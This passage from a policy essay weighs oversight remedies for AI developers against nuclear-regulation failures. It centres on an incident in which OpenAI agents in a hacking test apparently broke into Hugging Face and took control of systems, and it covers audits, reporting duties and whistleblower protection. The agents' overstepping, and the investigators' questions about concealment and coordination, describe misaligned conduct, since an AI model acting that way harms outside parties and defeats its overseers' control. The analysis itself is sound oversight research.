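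Keeping records costs a developer little compared with training a model, but reading them takes experts a lot of time, and some contain trade secrets. A regulator can require a company to keep records without making it publish them. After the break-in, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve evidence, The Next Web reported. House members complained in a letter from Representative Casar's office that the company had not released the relevant logs. A permanent duty to keep records would apply before anyone knew there was something to preserve. It would still not preserve facts that were never recorded, such as the true reading of a gauge that TEPCO's staff had adjusted before a test.

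### Complete answers, signed by a named person

The NRC requires information from operators to be complete as well as accurate. A similar duty for AI developers would guard against omissions in their reports. California's SB 53 partly provides this protection. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

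A duty of completeness doesn't guarantee candour. The NRC's rule was already in force when FENOC left the colour of the acid out of its answers. The duty works better with specific questions, because a company then can't claim that a fact was irrelevant. Arnold and Llerena list questions that an AI incident report should answer, including whether the developer had seen anything similar before. OpenAI could not have answered that question completely without mentioning the alert of 27 June, which it left out of two of its timelines. The main drawback is the time lawyers would have to spend, and cautious companies may send far more material than anyone can use.

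Lawmakers could also make a named executive sign the report and face a penalty for knowingly signing a false one. American chief executives already certify their companies' financial reports under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Personal liability would discourage false grading and reporting, and it would still apply to managers who left before the company was penalized for a false grade.

But an executive who is liable for what they know has a reason to know less, and may have someone junior sign instead. The man who exposed the cracks in TEPCO's steam dryer said he had been made to sign the report that omitted them. A rule could limit this by requiring signers to state what they checked and attach any written disagreement. A colleague's disagreement may be the only sign that a grade is too low.

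### Leniency for companies that come forward

Lighter penalties for prompt self-reports also encourage companies to report, though they let some offenders escape with little punishment. They work better for old misconduct, such as falsified tests that new managers discover in a company's files, than for faults that would mean a long delay.

AI developers may fear scrutiny more than fines. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, House Democrats sent it 23 questions, 42 attorneys general opened a broader investigation, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened his own, The Next Web reported. OpenAI deserved much of this attention, but other companies deciding whether to disclose an incident will have noticed it. Arnold and Llerena point out that while reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. Mandatory reporting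 removes some of that disadvantage.

### Protection for informants

Informants can reveal a failure at any step, including a false record that would satisfy an auditor. Tips led regulators to the misconduct at both TEPCO and Hamaoka.

SB 53 and California's older labour law bar a developer from retaliating against any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this protection covers reports of misleading public statements, failures to report a critical safety incident, and breaches of the company's own safety framework. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents are also protected if they report a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It is unclear which employees belong to this group.

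When one of these employees uses the anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide, the company must update the employee monthly and its directors quarterly. This is better than the system at Chubu, where those running the helpline asked the accused section to investigate itself.

The protections have three serious gaps:

- **Contractors and outside examiners.** Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, notes that SB 53 leaves out contractors, consultants and external auditors. TEPCO's informant had worked for GE, so a law that covered only TEPCO's employees would not have protected him.
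- **Near misses.** Suppose an OpenAI employee had thought in June that the hacking test should stop. The company had not clearly broken any law, and the employee could hardly have shown a danger to more than 50 people, so going to the state would have been risky.
- **Weak penalties.** California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. An employee can also sue, which is probably the stronger deterrent.

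A federal bill that Senator Charles Grassley proposed in 2025 would fill the first gap and much of the second. According to Luskin, it covers contractors and former employees, and requires only that they report a possible security vulnerability or violation in good faith. Wider protection would bring more mistaken accusations and some risk to trade secrets. Wider protection also depends on a competent recipient for the reports. Japan's ministry gave TEPCO the informant's name, and California's emergency office has no clear power to make a developer change anything.

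### What outside examiners could see in August 2026

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice. They had agreed on seven questions with the company:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
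4. How did their reasoning develop?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last investigation. The investigators read unredacted transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI used its right of redaction to remove some details of how it had trained and used the research model.

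METR and Redwood stated that the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. The examiners could therefore describe what the agents did but could not assess how OpenAI's staff had graded the June alert. They also did not check the claims in OpenAI's technical report or see it before it was published.

In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed access to only one week of data. METR's account supports part of this, since OpenAI set the dates and the data covered little more than that week. But OpenAI also supplied much of what the investigators asked for, and METR called the exercise an excellent precedent.

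Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. The magazine called for a regulator that could compel companies to hand over evidence. Common Dreams reported that experts have also proposed a new federal agency to investigate AI companies. An agency with the power to compel evidence could have examined the June decision whether or not OpenAI agreed.

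Two METR reviews of Anthropic's August risk report show a wider range of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers expected different terms in future.

For another section, METR received extensive additional non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider can partly disagree in this way only with enough evidence to redo the grading. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed, which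 is a long time for a fast-changing model.

### METR's case for root-cause investigations

METR wants developers to log every incident in which an agent acts against its users' or developer's intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or review them closely. By May 2026, METR had documented 44 such incidents involving agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

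An investigation would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were running and whether the agents might have done something worse. It would then look for the cause by searching the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour and checking whether particular training runs had rewarded it. Researchers might also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. The August investigation covered much of the first part but did not look for the cause.

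The cause also affects the severity grade, because behaviour that training rewarded may appear in other models. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests first publishing the basic facts from a narrower investigation.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing outside evaluators inside companies, with the same access as employees, before anything goes wrong. Apollo has an interest here, because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face incident supports its argument. That problem arose too early in development for tests of a finished model to have caught it.

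### The remedies applied to four cases

The table gives a rough judgement of whether each remedy would have exposed the problem sooner.

| Remedy | Tokyo Electric | Davis-Besse | Hamaoka | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low reporting threshold, few consequences | Probably for many cracks, if a report had not forced a repair; not for the rigged leak test | Unlikely: inspectors already knew most of the signs | No: there was no event to report | Probably: a report on the June alert could have come before the attack |
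| Original results and kept records | Probably: GE's English reports mentioned cracks that the Japanese ones left out | Probably, by a few months: the videotape showed the acid | Yes: Chubu could not defend its account once the NRA asked for the contractor's reports | Unlikely: OpenAI had the records but missed their meaning |
| Duty of completeness | Perhaps: staff could not have said that the law required no report | No: the duty already existed | Perhaps: it would have covered the discarded waves, but staff were already lying | No: OpenAI did not know about the attack |
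| Grading by outsiders with real access | Perhaps: they could have assessed the shrouds, but staff fooled an inspector at the leak test | Probably, if they had insisted on seeing the bare lid | Yes: a fresh simulation would have cast doubt on the chosen waves | Perhaps, if they had been inside OpenAI by June |
| Lighter penalties for self-reports | Unlikely: staff mainly feared delay | No: nobody knew about the hole | Unlikely: staff mainly feared delay | No: staff saw nothing to confess |
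| Protection for informants | Probably: many insiders kept quiet for years | Perhaps in autumn 2001, when some staff had watched the tape | Probably: colleagues objected more than six years before the NRA got its tip | Perhaps: one team saw the agents' messages in May |
| Personal liability | Perhaps, though it might have made some staff hide more | Unlikely: lying to the NRC was already a crime | Perhaps: executives would have had reason to ask how staff chose the waves | Unlikely: the June decision looks like an honest mistake |

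Access to original records would have helped most in the nuclear cases, because each company had documents that contradicted what it told the regulator. That judgement relies on hindsight, since nobody knew in advance which pages mattered. A Japanese official with English inspection reports from seventeen reactors would still have had to compare them with the Japanese versions. At OpenAI, staff had the evidence but did not connect it, so a prompt report to someone outside would probably have helped more than access to the records.

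### Audits planned and proposed

Brundage and colleagues describe what an auditor would need at each of their four levels of assurance. The last column gives their estimate from January 2026. In setting dates for the top two levels, they assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

| Level | Length of audit | Typical access | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, and a few internal facts | Already |
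| 2, moderate | Months or longer | Some of the model's internals, samples of test logs, past incidents, decision records and staff interviews | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Everything inside the models, and authority to examine any decision | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Possibly late 2027 |

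The first two levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. That weakness matters less for under-grading than for falsification, because the records behind a low grade are often genuine. At the second level, an auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests and read its records of how it decided to release a model. That should be enough to dispute many conveniently low grades.

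Governments have started to require or encourage audits. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require large developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under the White House accord, the deadline for hiring outside auditors is 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies may therefore hire their auditors before those standards exist.

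In July, six House members from both parties proposed mandatory security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the Senate, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the NRC keeps resident inspectors at reactors. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if it became law in January 2027, they would not begin until mid-2028.

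Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could verify. Cotra writes as an insider who took part in the August investigation. This concern is a strong reason not to treat an audit as proof that a model is safe. But an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it described, reported all the results and followed its own rules, and these checks would catch some under-grading.

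### Payment, secrecy and missed evidence

An auditor who depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. METR and Redwood worked unpaid, but an industry-wide system can't rely on charities. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient one, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors. A regulator could go further by choosing the auditor and billing the company, as the NRC bills companies for its own inspections.

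Waiting periods would be hard to impose because the pool of experts is small. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that California must strengthen its system for assessing AI. One person who worked on their report has since joined Anthropic, another joined OpenAI, and a third joined the state office that receives incident reports.

Confidentiality is a fair concern, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers as well as competitors. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public then has to trust that the summary is fair. METR states whether a company removed anything important, which is a useful safeguard and takes almost no effort. Too much secrecy also keeps the government from using what it learns. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws stop officials from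 sharing companies' assessments of their internal models, even with federal agencies that could act on them.

Even full access doesn't help an examiner who misreads the evidence, like the Davis-Besse inspector who may have seen photographs of the rust-coloured acid. METR had a similar problem in August, when its staff took some time to notice several errors by the AI agents helping them read the transcripts.

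Training helps, but a regulator could also require companies to record with each low grade what they would expect to see if it were wrong. Davis-Besse's staff blamed leaking flanges for the acid on the lid. When the 1999 check found no leaks, even an inspector who knew nothing about corrosion could have seen that this explanation had failed. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff could have written that agents taking an ordinary hacking test would leave the company's own systems alone, and by 7 July they knew that agents had taken control of one.
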